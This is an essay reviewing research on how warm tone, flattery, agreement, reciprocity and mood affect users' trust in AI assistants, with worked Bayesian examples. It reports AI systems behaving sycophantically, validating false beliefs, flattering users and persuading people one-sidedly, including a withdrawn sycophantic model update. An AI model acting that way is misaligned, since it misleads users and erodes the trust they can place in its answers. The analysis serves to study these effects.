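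Ecological validity requires only that the cue be correlated with the thing judged, not that one cause the other. If polished interfaces tend to come with accurate models, then "it looks polished, so it is probably accurate" is a founded heuristic, even though the resulting trust is unwarranted in the causal sense. This kind of heuristic can help someone choose among systems she has never tried, but it won't help her notice when the one she chose gets worse. A's record can help with both, if she keeps checking.

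### From the model to the user's judgement

Liao and Sundar apply similar ideas to AI in their MATCH model. The letters stand for the steps that convey trustworthiness to the user: model, affordances, trustworthiness cues and heuristics.

The model's trustworthiness rests on its ability, benevolence and integrity, none of which the user can observe directly. She gets cues from what the system offers her (its affordances), which includes its answers, information about how the model works and performs, and ways of interacting with it. She either evaluates a cue rigorously or applies a heuristic to it.

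They illustrate this with an imaginary app, HealthChecker, which suggests diagnoses from a list of symptoms. Its users are Eric, a patient with no special knowledge of medicine or AI, and Jessie, a primary care doctor. The table shows how Eric might respond to some of the app's cues.

| Cue | Eric's likely heuristic | Liao and Sundar's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis matches his own guess | It agrees with me, so it is capable | Probably unfounded |
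| The app gives a complex explanation | It can explain itself, so it is capable | Unfounded |
| Doctors rate its diagnoses highly | Experts endorse it, so it is reliable | Founded |
| A review board has certified it | An authority approves it, so it is reliable | Founded |
| It has a sleek design and a chatbot | It is new and cool, so it is good | Irrelevant to the model |

Whether a heuristic is well founded can depend on who uses it. Jessie is usually right about common diseases, so the app's agreement with her is some evidence of its ability. Its agreement with Eric is much weaker evidence. Jessie can also check whether the reasoning in the app's explanation makes medical sense, so she doesn't need a heuristic about explanations.

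Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if it meets three conditions:

- **Truthfulness:** the system's creators use it honestly, with no intention to deceive.
- **Relevance:** it reflects the model's ability, the intentions behind it or its process, or at least provides supporting evidence about them.
- **Calibration:** it leads the intended users to a level of trust that matches the attribute it reflects.

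The calibration condition is the hardest to meet, because a cue can be honest and relevant and still mislead. Eric may be impressed by any accuracy figure with a decimal point if he doesn't know what a good one would be. Liao and Sundar expect a cue to calibrate trust if users can evaluate it carefully and are motivated to, or if it doesn't trigger an unfounded heuristic. To check this, they suggest Jacovi and colleagues' intervention test, which strictly speaking tests whether trust is warranted.

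They seem too quick to dismiss the sleek design as irrelevant. Their reason is that it doesn't correspond to any attribute of the model, but their own relevance condition allows supporting evidence from outside the model. If more polished medical apps tended to be more accurate, polish would be such evidence. We would need data on medical apps to know whether they are, and the answer could change from year to year.

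Liao and Sundar want designers to make the heuristics people already use better founded, rather than stop people from using them. For example, people tend to anchor on their first impression of a system, so when they first open it, a designer can show them how well it performs. If every appeal to a heuristic counted as manipulation, this would too, because it takes advantage of a known bias.

### Expensive cues

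Users can't inspect a developer's intentions, so the truthfulness condition is hard to enforce. To address this, Liao and Sundar draw on signalling theory, which studies how people and animals convey qualities that others can't see. Gigerenzer and Goldstein mention male toads, which judge a rival's size by the pitch of his croak before deciding whether to fight him. In the dark, a tiny toad with a deep croak can fool them, but if every small toad could croak deeply, listening would be pointless. According to the theory, a signal stays reliable when sending it requires something that signallers with less of the quality can't spare.

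Liao and Sundar therefore recommend trustworthiness cues that developers can present believably only by investing money, time or infrastructure. In the HealthChecker example, an accuracy figure requires little extra investment because it comes straight out of the development process. Careful documentation requires more, as does a feature that lets patients read doctors' feedback. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that this recommendation could put small companies at a disadvantage.

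An expensive cue is reliable only if it is also harder for an untrustworthy system to produce than for a trustworthy one. Suppose an audit certificate would bring a developer £1 million in extra business, and that 80% of trustworthy systems would pass the audit, compared with 20% of the rest. Before paying the fee, a developer that knows its system is trustworthy expects to gain £800,000 by applying, and one that knows its system isn't expects to gain £200,000. If the fee is £500,000 and developers care only about profit, only those with trustworthy systems apply, so a certificate is conclusive. If the fee is £100,000, everybody applies, and a certificate is good evidence but not conclusive. If the auditor passed anyone who paid, a certificate would carry no information, whatever the fee.

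By this standard, some of Liao and Sundar's expensive cues are weak. They rate a customisation feature as one of the most expensive, but it probably costs about as much to build for a bad model as for a good one. HealthChecker's certificate also comes from the company's own review board, so Eric's deference to authority is well founded only if the board sometimes refuses certification.

### An audit certificate and a warm tone

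Suppose that half of all assistants are trustworthy on questions about medicines, and that every developer has applied for the audit once. The certificate then appears on 80% of the trustworthy assistants and 20% of the others. A warm tone appears on 90% of both. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an assistant is trustworthy, once the user has noticed a cue:

P(trustworthy | cue) = P(cue | trustworthy) × P(trustworthy) / P(cue)

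For the certificate, this is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. For the warm tone, it is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5, the same as her starting probability.

But the user may interpret an assistant's warmth as she would a person's. Perhaps 80% of the trustworthy people in her life are warm, and only 20% of the others are. If she applies those figures to assistants, a warm tone raises her confidence from 50% to 80%, as much as a certificate would, but the increase of 30 percentage points is unwarranted.

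| Cue | Share of trustworthy assistants with it | Share of others with it | Probability if present | Probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit certificate | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Warm tone, in fact | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Warm tone, as she interprets it | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Out of 1,000 assistants, 900 are warm. She expects 720 of these to be trustworthy, but only 450 are. She also underestimates plain assistants like A, giving them a 20% chance of being trustworthy when the true chance is 50%.

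The damage is greater when she combines cues. Suppose an assistant is warm but has no certificate, and that the two cues are independent among trustworthy assistants and among untrustworthy ones. The missing certificate should lower her estimate to 20%, but she wrongly counts the warm tone as evidence of trustworthiness and returns to 50%, so a real warning has no effect.

The certificate can also lose its value if developers can reapply in secret until they pass. After five attempts, about 67% of the untrustworthy assistants and nearly all of the trustworthy ones will have a certificate, so having one raises the probability that an assistant is trustworthy to only 60%.

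These numbers are invented, and 80% is probably too high even for people. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth by whether an assistant's replies lead users to infer good intentions, but a person can have good intentions and know nothing about drugs. Still, a person's attention is scarce, so spending an hour of it on somebody is some evidence that she cares, whereas a chatbot can give the same attention to everyone at once.

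### What warmth goes with in language models

The assumption that warmth is equally common in good and bad assistants also needs checking. The best-known evidence that warmth and quality are connected comes from Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, in which warmth training raised error rates. How far we can generalise from this result depends on the details of the experiments.

The training conversations were balanced across several kinds of request, such as factual questions, advice and code. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the replies and published its instructions, which were to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, express empathy, validate the person's feelings, offer reassurance and use an inclusive "we". They measured warmth by using a small language model to calculate how much more likely each reply was after words like "My friend said" than after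 "The stranger said". Human raters confirmed that the new replies seemed warmer. Most of the increase in warmth came in the first two passes through the data, so they tested the models from that point.

The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions reworded as conversation. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. Warmth training added 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 8.4 on misconceptions, in addition to the increase on medical questions. The average rise was about 60% of the original error rate. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.)

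The gap widened when users revealed a mistaken belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. But the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested other explanations. Warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the training hadn't simply weakened their safeguards. The *Nature* version adds GPT-4o to the models trained on cold replies, and all three consistently made fewer errors than their warm counterparts. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. Instructing models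 to be warm, instead of training them, lowered performance by as much as 14 points in one model when users stated false beliefs.

One weakness is that the rewriting instructions included validating people's feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings may go on to validate beliefs, in which case part of the harm comes from that instruction and not from friendliness in general. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions of warmth might give different results. They also don't know how often real users share their emotions when they ask factual questions.

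### Replications and exceptions

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* argues that Ibrahim and colleagues should have made a neutral comparison, and it reports one. The study trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with either the original replies or warm ones. Training on the original replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones. On multiple-choice questions from the same medical exam collection, accuracy fell by 2, 3 and 10 points with the original replies and by 3, 4 and 9 with the warm ones. The paper attributes most of the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

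Its results on sycophancy are less informative. All three models gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time before any training, so they had little room to get worse.

The paper also tested warm instructions without further training, which raised some scores and lowered others. One set of instructions cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%. The same instructions raised a small Llama model's score in mathematics from 39% to 65% but halved its score in medical reasoning. Emotional messages made the models more honest on one test but usually worsened their medical reasoning, and one model sometimes responded to emotional medical questions by recommending crisis services instead of answering.

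The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold-trained models lost little or nothing, but they were much larger and trained on a tenth as many conversations. Perhaps almost any such training harms small models, while larger ones are harmed mainly by the warmth. The disagreement makes little difference to B's user. If Ibrahim and colleagues are right and a warm tone appears in, say, 80% of trustworthy assistants and 90% of the others, seeing it should lower her estimate from 50% to 47%. If their critics are right, her estimate should stay at 50%, so neither view supports an estimate anywhere near 80%.

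Other work suggests that warmth and sycophancy are connected but separable. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) asked models to play characters with different personalities. More agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models and less sycophantic in one. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that training models on warm, calming replies to disagreeable users could make the models both warmer and harder to talk into harmful answers.

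The connection between warmth and sycophancy may lie quite deep in the models. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) used steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal activity as it writes. Steering away from sycophancy made the model less warm, even when the researchers steered towards warmth at the same time and had removed the overlap between the two patterns.

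Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the tension may come from the human writing models learn from, in which warmth and honesty often conflict, and from people who reward warmth over correctness when they rate chatbots' replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that data on which replies people prefer were not consistently more sycophantic than the example replies models learn to imitate, so if that finding is right, ratings can't be the whole explanation.

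### When every developer can be warm

A cue can be informative while it is rare and lose its value as it spreads. For example, a friendly tone might at first appear on 60% of trustworthy assistants and 20% of the others, because only developers who care about their users bother with it. Seeing it then raises the probability that an assistant is trustworthy from 50% to 75%, so users reasonably learn to trust warm assistants. This gives every other developer a reason to copy the tone, which they can do without stating anything false. Once it appears on 90% of both kinds of assistant, it no longer helps users tell them apart, but users may keep trusting it out of habit.

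Developers can copy a warm tone with little effort. Ibrahim and colleagues needed fewer than 4,000 rewritten replies, and written instructions alone had some effect. In August 2025, after users complained that GPT-5 was too cold, OpenAI made it use phrases like "good question" more often. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the company was rolling out the change worldwide within a day. OpenAI also reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, so this model may have become warmer without becoming less honest. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objects that the company didn't explain how praising people's questions differs from sycophancy. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because that April it had released an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three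 days later, as it recounts in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Warmth seems too common among recent models to be of much use as a cue for trust. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 scenarios that invited sycophancy and 110 in which a model could fail by being too cold. Failure rates for sycophancy ranged from 26% to 64%, but seven of the models were too cold in at most 5.5% of the relevant scenarios. The exception, Grok 4.6, was too cold in 26% and was also the least sycophantic.

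We can treat these eight models like the German cities. They form 28 pairs, and a user who noticed only whether a model was cold could tell the two apart in just the 7 pairs that include Grok. In all 7, Grok was the colder model and the less sycophantic. As a cue to resisting sycophancy, warmth therefore had a discrimination rate of 25% and an ecological validity of zero. This result doesn't support the rule that a kind assistant will be careful. But it depends entirely on one unusual model, and sycophancy is only one part of trustworthiness, so we shouldn't conclude that cold assistants are better in general.

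A developer who wants to stand out by being plain faces a practical problem, because users who have learned to expect warmth may take its absence as a bad sign. When *FIGS* instructed the eight models to put accuracy first, all of them became colder, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on the scenarios about coldness rose from 5.5% to 42%.

Signalling theory gives users a reason to look instead for behaviour that would work against an untrustworthy assistant's aims. If B told the user that it wasn't sure about her two medicines and that she should call her pharmacist, she might be disappointed and end the conversation. A developer who mainly wanted to keep her talking would lose more by this than one who wanted her to be safe, so B's admission is better evidence of trustworthiness than a compliment. It isn't proof, since a developer could also script a few modest admissions for show.

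## Liking, reciprocity and affect as routes to trust

B thanked the user, praised her question and put her at ease. Each of these could raise her trust through a different shortcut. She might believe B because she likes it, feel that she owes it something, or take her good mood as a sign that nothing can go wrong. Psychologists described all three long before language models existed, but the evidence that they affect trust in chatbots is much stronger for some than for others.

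### Politeness towards a desktop computer

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford developed the theory that computers are social actors, which holds that people treat machines according to the social rules they use with each other. They argued that our brains evolved when only living creatures behaved socially, so even faint social signals from a machine set off automatic responses. People can respond this way without believing that the computer has feelings.

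Their first experiment, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, quizzed them and praised its own teaching, and then the students rated it. People usually rate an interviewer more kindly when he asks about himself than when someone else asks about him. If students treated the computer like a person, they should rate it more kindly when they typed their answers into the same machine than into an identical one next door. They did, with average scores of 5.6 and 4.5, though each group had only ten students.

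Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants and the original script. This time both groups gave an average score of 5.7. Heyselaar thinks this is because a computer with any social behaviour was a novelty in the early 1990s, and people stop responding socially to a technology once they are used to it. But the original experiment had only ten people in each group, so its result may have been a fluke. Heyselaar also points out that people now assume computers share data, so participants may have been polite to both machines.

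The failed replication provides little direct evidence about chatbots. Nass and colleagues had deliberately removed most social cues, so the computer called itself "this computer" and never used the participant's name. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the theory will hold for chatbots because they are still new and give much stronger social cues. That is a reasonable guess, but if Heyselaar is right about novelty, the effect should weaken as chatbots become ordinary. Either way, we can't assume that a 1997 finding applies to today's assistants.

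### Liking and flattery

The liking heuristic is roughly "I like it, so it is probably right" or "I like it, so it is on my side". Flattery, similarity and agreement can all trigger it, and a chatbot can supply all three in a single reply. The heuristic fails when what makes us like someone is unrelated to what they know.

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested flattery from a computer on 41 people who worked with it on a cooperative task. One group received praise they believed was sincere, a second was flattered with praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and a third received neutral feedback. The flattered group felt better than the neutral group, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the computer. Their responses resembled those of the group that believed the praise was sincere.

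If the flattered participants had been weighing the praise as evidence, knowing that it was automatic should have cancelled its effect. So telling users that B compliments everyone might not protect them. But the groups had only about 14 people each, and the experiment measured participants' mood and their opinion of the computer. It didn't show that anyone became more willing to believe the computer about something else.

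Even between people, it is uncertain whether being liked leads to influence. Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis of 69 studies found that ingratiation makes people like the ingratiator, but that being liked does not reliably bring rewards. Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003) found that ingratiation at work had a modest positive association with being liked and with getting others to do what the ingratiator wanted. Klein's 2025 meta-analysis of social cues in chatbots also reports modest effects.

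A compliment can be informative when it comes from someone who rarely gives one. Praise from an assistant that praises every question may make the user feel clever, but it doesn't separate good questions from bad ones, so it has a discrimination rate of zero in the sense used for the German cities.

### Similarity

People tend to like and trust those who resemble them, and a machine can create a resemblance by copying a person's movements. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which 69 students wore virtual-reality helmets and listened to a digital figure argue for a campus security policy. For half of them, the figure copied their own head movements after a four-second delay, and for the rest it copied the previous participant's. Students whose own movements were copied rated the figure as more persuasive and likeable. The researchers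 excluded eight students who noticed the copying, so the result applies only to imitation that people don't notice.

Instead of nodding along, a text chatbot can imitate a user's vocabulary or mention her job and hobbies, but this works less reliably. Yazan and colleagues review experiments on tailored arguments from language models and find conflicting results. When GPT-4 had information about people in one experiment, it persuaded them better than human opponents did, but in another, with 77,000 participants, tailoring made no difference. Yazan and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people relied less on language models that wrote in the participants' own sociolect (the variety of language typical of a social group). People may hear such imitation as mockery or a sales technique, and a chatbot that opens with the user's profession is easier to catch than the nodding figure.

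### Agreement

Of the three, agreement has the best evidence in current chatbots. In Cheng (2025), some participants imagined themselves in a written story about a quarrel, and others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both settings, sycophantic replies gained people's trust, but also made them more certain that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

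Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that more than 2,400 people took part and that, in the experiment with written stories, the comparison was a model instructed to criticise the user politely. Part of the difference may come from the criticism, because people may defend their position less after hearing that they were wrong. A comparison with a model that took no side would separate the effect of criticism from that of sycophancy.

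Sometimes people trust agreement for bad reasons even when they are thinking about it. A person who believes she has argued well expects others to agree, so their agreement seems to confirm their good judgement. HealthChecker's agreement with a doctor is some evidence of its ability for the same reason. But if a chatbot would also have agreed with the opposite view, its agreement is no evidence of its judgement or the user's.

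Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested whether a chatbot's agreement works better with or without compliments. Their 224 American participants each discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. Each chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Two then took the participant's side, while the other two kept giving both sides. In each pair, one chatbot was complimentary and the other was businesslike. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7.

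| | Took the participant's side | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Businesslike | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Taking the participant's side made the businesslike chatbot seem more authentic and the complimentary one less authentic. Twenty-six people who talked to the chatbot that both praised and agreed with them expressed scepticism in their written comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man who talked to the businesslike chatbot that agreed with him thought it did so because he was making good points, not because of its programming, but its instructions were to argue for whatever he believed.

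The combination of style and stance had a small effect, accounting for about 2% of the variation in authenticity ratings. Participants who found the chatbot authentic tended to trust it, and Sun and Wang infer that the combination affected trust indirectly, through authenticity. But participants gave both ratings after the same conversation, so those who trusted the chatbot for other reasons may then have called it authentic.

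Whatever the style, agreement also reduced reactance from 2.75 to 2.09. Reactance is the irritation and resistance people feel when they think someone is pushing them. Lower reactance went with more cognitive trust and a greater wish to use the chatbot again, but its estimated effect on affective trust was practically zero. So agreeing may increase trust in a chatbot simply because it doesn't annoy people, without creating much affection.

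Oddly, agreement and praise together aroused suspicion in this experiment, whereas sycophantic models gained people's confidence in Cheng's. One reason may be the subject, since people probably want to hear that they were right about a quarrel more than about self-driving cars. Another may be that Sun and Wang's agreeing chatbots gave a balanced view and then abandoned it as soon as the participant spoke, which makes the sycophancy much easier to notice. If these explanations are right, the user is most at risk when she already hopes that the two medicines are safe together and B tells her so in its first reply.

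### Reciprocity

People usually feel obliged to return a favour. At first this feeling involves no belief about the other party, but it becomes a route to trust when a user repays an assistant by accepting its next suggestion, giving it the benefit of the doubt or telling it something private.

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people reciprocate help from a machine. Seventy-six participants first searched the web on a computer, which gave half of them very useful results and the other half mediocre ones. The researchers then asked them to help a computer match its colours to human perception by comparing colours on a screen for as long as they liked. Half of each group did this on the computer they had used for the search, and half on an identical one.

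People who stayed with the computer that had helped them made 11.0 comparisons on average, against 5.9 for those who moved to a second computer. They also spent longer on the task (104 seconds against 60) and did it more accurately. A good mood or a belief that computers are useful would not alone explain these differences, because either should have made people work equally hard on both machines. After mediocre results, people made more mistakes when working for the same computer than for a new one, which Fogg and Nass interpret as retaliation.

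The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper gives a *t* statistic of 14.6 for the number of comparisons, which with 38 people would put the two groups almost five standard deviations apart. Effects that large are very rare in social psychology, so the figure is probably a misprint. The result also concerns only effort, because nobody asked the participants whether they would believe the computer.

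Self-disclosure is a closer match to trust, because someone who confides in a chatbot accepts vulnerability to it. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) found that people's willingness to reveal intimate information to a computer depended on whether the computer first revealed something about itself (reciprocity) and on the sequence of the exchange. A second experiment indicated that these exchanges could affect how people later behaved as consumers. A company could use such exchanges to learn more about its customers and then sell them more.

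Later results are mixed. In *You Go First*, 86 participants talked to a supposed chatbot that a person was secretly operating. It disclosed things about itself to only some of them, and the preliminary analysis found no significant difference in the friendship that formed. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had participants answer increasingly personal questions, a procedure designed to make strangers friends quickly. Across two experiments with 492 participants, replies written by a language model created more closeness in emotional conversations than replies written by people, but only when participants believed the model's replies came from a person. The researchers attribute this advantage to the model's greater self-disclosure.

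This makes sense if people treat a shared secret as a sign of good intentions. Someone who tells a friend about her divorce risks having it repeated, and she would be less likely to take that risk with a friend she meant to betray. Reciprocity is a fairly sound basis for some trust among people because favours and confidences require a sacrifice. A chatbot can produce the same words without risking anything, as B does when it "admits" that it sometimes struggles to find the right words.

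Even if disclosure works, exchanging secrets with a chatbot may lead a user to trust it only to keep hers. Whether it does depends on how the developer handles data, not on anything the chatbot has confided. The case that reciprocity builds trust in current chatbots rests mainly on old experiments with desktop computers, and the best new result depends on people thinking that the machine is human.

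### Affect

Paul Slovic and his colleagues coined the term "affect heuristic" for judging how risky something is by how one feels about it. People usually judge riskier technologies to be less beneficial, because they tend to consider whatever they like both useful and safe. In reality, we might expect risk and benefit to rise together, since people tend to put up with a dangerous technology only if it is very useful. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson (2000) found that people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had high benefits tended to judge its risks lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. The inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit was also stronger under time pressure.

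A pleasant conversation with B could work in the same way. The user feels calm and takes that feeling as information about the two medicines, without asking where it comes from. She doesn't need to form any opinion of B's competence.

A small shift in perceived risk can change what she does. Suppose the trouble of calling the pharmacist counts as 1 unit of harm, and a bad drug interaction, which the pharmacist would catch, counts as 30. She should call if she thinks the chance of an interaction is above 1/30, or about 3.3%. If she puts the chance at 5%, the expected harm from not calling is 1.5 units, so she calls. If B's manner lowers her estimate to 2%, the expected harm is 0.6 units, so she doesn't. The figures are invented, but the example shows that B could affect her safety without noticeably changing her answers to a trust questionnaire.

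Feelings carry information about risk in some settings. An experienced nurse's unease about a patient may reflect hundreds of earlier cases. The heuristic of judging risk by feeling fails when the feeling comes from something other than the risk itself, such as someone's tone when discussing it.

The best evidence on emotional language in chatbots doesn't support this route to trust. Besides varying warmth and competence, Kadambi and colleagues had 57 participants talk to chatbots that differed in two kinds of empathy. A chatbot with high affective empathy appeared to share the participant's feelings, while one with high cognitive empathy showed that it understood them. Raising affective empathy from low to high made the chatbot seem 1.3 points warmer on a seven-point scale and participants feel slightly closer to it, but had no detectable effect on trust. Raising cognitive empathy increased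 trust by 0.5 points and perceived competence by 0.8.

Participants apparently felt that the chatbot understood their situation but didn't share their feelings about it. However, each rating followed only two exchanges, on topics such as biology or relationships, and nobody had to act on the answers, so there was little risk for participants to underestimate because of a good feeling. None of the chatbot experiments described so far measured how dangerous people thought it would be to follow the advice, which is the judgement the affect heuristic is supposed to change. The heuristic is well established for hazards in general, but its role in trust in chatbots is mostly a plausible extrapolation.

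### Warmth compared with competence

The other 58 participants in Kadambi and colleagues' study met chatbots that varied in warmth and competence. Competence affected their trust almost four times as much as warmth did. The comparison is fair in that the instructions changed both traits about equally noticeably. Participants' ratings shifted by 2.97 points for competence and 2.83 for warmth.

| Change in the chatbot | How much more competent or warm it seemed | Increase in trust |
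|---|---|---|
| Competence, low to medium | 2.47 | 1.97 |
| Competence, medium to high | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Warmth, low to medium | 1.75 | 0.54 |
| Warmth, medium to high | 1.08 | 0.06 |

Nearly all the benefit of warmth came from making the chatbot friendly rather than cold. Participants noticed the difference between a friendly chatbot and a very friendly one, but they trusted both about equally.

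Warmth may have raised trust partly through a halo effect, in which people who like one quality in something also think better of its other qualities. Participants rated the warmest chatbot 0.40 points more competent than the coldest. The competence instructions raised perceived competence by 2.97 points and trust by 2.31, or about 0.78 points of trust per point of perceived competence. At that rate, the halo effect would account for 0.40 × 0.78 ≈ 0.31 points of trust, about half of the 0.60 points that warmth added. This estimate is rough because it assumes that competence inferred from a friendly tone affects trust as much as competence inferred from good answers.

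Competence had a stronger halo effect on perceived warmth than warmth had on perceived competence. The most competent chatbot was rated 0.86 points warmer than the least competent, though both had the same instructions on warmth. Developers could apparently make an assistant seem somewhat warmer by making it more useful. Warmth had a large effect on ratings of human-likeness, raising them by 1.3 points, while competence had no significant effect on them.

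These participants were mostly students, with an average age of about 21. Each encountered all nine combinations of warmth and competence in one sitting, which makes the differences between chatbots easier to notice than they would be for someone who uses a single assistant.

### Decisions that trust doesn't explain

In the scenario for Yazan and colleagues' flood-defence experiment, experts had assessed the risks of a fictional city's automatic flood barrier and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for public services. Participants said whether they approved the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

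All participants received the same counterarguments. The warm assistants opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. Half of the assistants, including both warm and neutral ones, tailored their explanations to the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Unlike Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training, these changes did not alter the substance of the answers.

| Assistant | How warm it seemed (1–7) | Loss of confidence in the experts | Switched, of those who first approved |
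|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 4.24 | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.73 | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 5.37 | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 5.46 | 8.2 points | 56% |

The assistant with neither warmth nor tailoring was the most persuasive. Without tailoring, warmth reduced the loss of confidence by 7.7 points after adjustment for participants' characteristics. With tailoring, warmth made no significant difference, and its average effect across both conditions was close to zero. The experiment therefore supports the claim that warmth didn't help, but it is only weak evidence that warmth generally makes an assistant less persuasive.

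Warmth didn't detectably change trust either. Yazan and colleagues asked people whether they felt secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant (emotional trust), and whether it was unbiased, honest and had integrity ("competent trust"). The second scale therefore measured perceived integrity more than ability. The estimated effects of warmth were 0.03 points on the first scale and −0.07 on the second. Given the margins of error, warmth is unlikely to have raised either by more than about a third of a point.

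Yet 166 (57%) of the 291 people who had first sided with the experts changed their minds. Only 11 of the other 116 switched to the experts' side. Support for the budget fell from 71% to 33%, although average confidence in the experts fell only from 67 to 60.

We can't attribute this result to trust in AI alone, because no comparison group read the same counterarguments in a leaflet or heard them from a person, and nobody heard the experts reply. Any one-sided case might have changed as many minds about an imaginary barrier. But the experiment does show that an assistant can have this much influence without warmth or tailoring. Someone who worried only about B's charm might overlook a plain assistant that misled people just as effectively.

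### Why the experiments disagree

The results look less contradictory when we compare how much warmth each experiment added. Current models are friendly by default, and participants gave even Yazan and colleagues' neutral assistants an average warmth rating of 4.49 out of 7. The warm assistants averaged 5.41, which is 0.92 points higher. The step from medium to high warmth in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment was similar, at 1.08 points, and both increases added practically nothing to trust. The scales are not strictly comparable, but both results suggest that extra warmth does little to increase trust once an assistant is reasonably pleasant.

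Sun and Wang had the same difficulty. They instructed their businesslike chatbots to avoid all praise and emotion, but participants rated them almost as complimentary as the others (4.81 against 4.97), so it is hard to tell how much of their result comes from compliments. We also know little about cold assistants, since most experiments compare a pleasant chatbot with a slightly more pleasant one. B may be trusted only slightly more than A if A's plain manner is neutral, but the difference could be larger if A is curt.

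Suspicion is a popular explanation for why friendliness sometimes backfires. On this account, people accept one friendly cue but start to wonder about the motive when several come at once. This fits Sun and Wang's results well, but not those of Yazan and colleagues. If suspicion grew with each cue, their assistant that used both praise and tailoring should have been the least persuasive, yet it did about as well as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have signalled an intent to persuade. They also suggest that references to a person's hobbies seem natural from a warm assistant and out of place from a neutral one. They didn't ask participants whether they felt manipulated, so we can't tell whether suspicion played a part.

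Emojis may also have made the warm assistants look less competent, and the tailored answers were about 21 words longer but contained no more information about the budget. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for how easy the answers were to read, neither warmth alone nor tailoring alone still had a significant effect. But warmth and tailoring both made the text easier to read, so the adjustment may have removed part of the effect the study was trying to measure.

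Results also depend on whether a study measures attitudes or decisions. A small change in opinion can reverse a yes-or-no decision if the person was nearly undecided, while someone with firm views can lose a lot of confidence and still decide the same way. This may be why warmth affected confidence in the experts but not the decisions. Similarly, people who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's integrity less than others did but were more likely to follow its advice. Yazan and colleagues suggest that such people may overrate their ability to judge the advice, or may use it without thinking highly of its source.

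In the same team's earlier experiment on factual questions, a warm style made people more likely to agree with the chatbot, mainly when they were uncertain. Someone asking about two medicines is uncertain and has a lot at stake, unlike someone deciding on a fictional budget. It would be rash to conclude from the flood-barrier study that warmth is harmless in medical advice.

### Weeks instead of minutes

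Participants in these experiments spent minutes with a chatbot, whereas many users return to the same one for months. The theories differ on what happens over that time. If Heyselaar is right, people respond less to social cues as the novelty wears off. Heyselaar cites a study in which participants talked to a chatbot repeatedly over three weeks, and their ratings of its likeability, believability and intimacy fell with every conversation. But that chatbot was older and much less capable than today's, so people may just have grown tired of its poor replies.

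Some evidence points in the other direction. In the simulated romance scam, people trusted a language model more than a human partner after a week of messages, but they didn't know it was a machine, and Kleinert and colleagues' results suggest that this makes a big difference. In a longitudinal randomised trial of companion chatbots by Guingrich and Graziano (2025), mentioned by Kadambi and colleagues, participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like also reported greater changes in how they related to other people. This suggests that long use can have effects outside the conversation, but it doesn't show whether people became more willing to believe what the chatbot said.

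Long use also lets people observe an assistant's track record, which could make their trust better founded. The user who talks to B every day will eventually catch some of its mistakes, at least on subjects where she finds out the truth. But by then she may be too fond of it to draw the right conclusion from them, as McAllister predicted for trust between colleagues.

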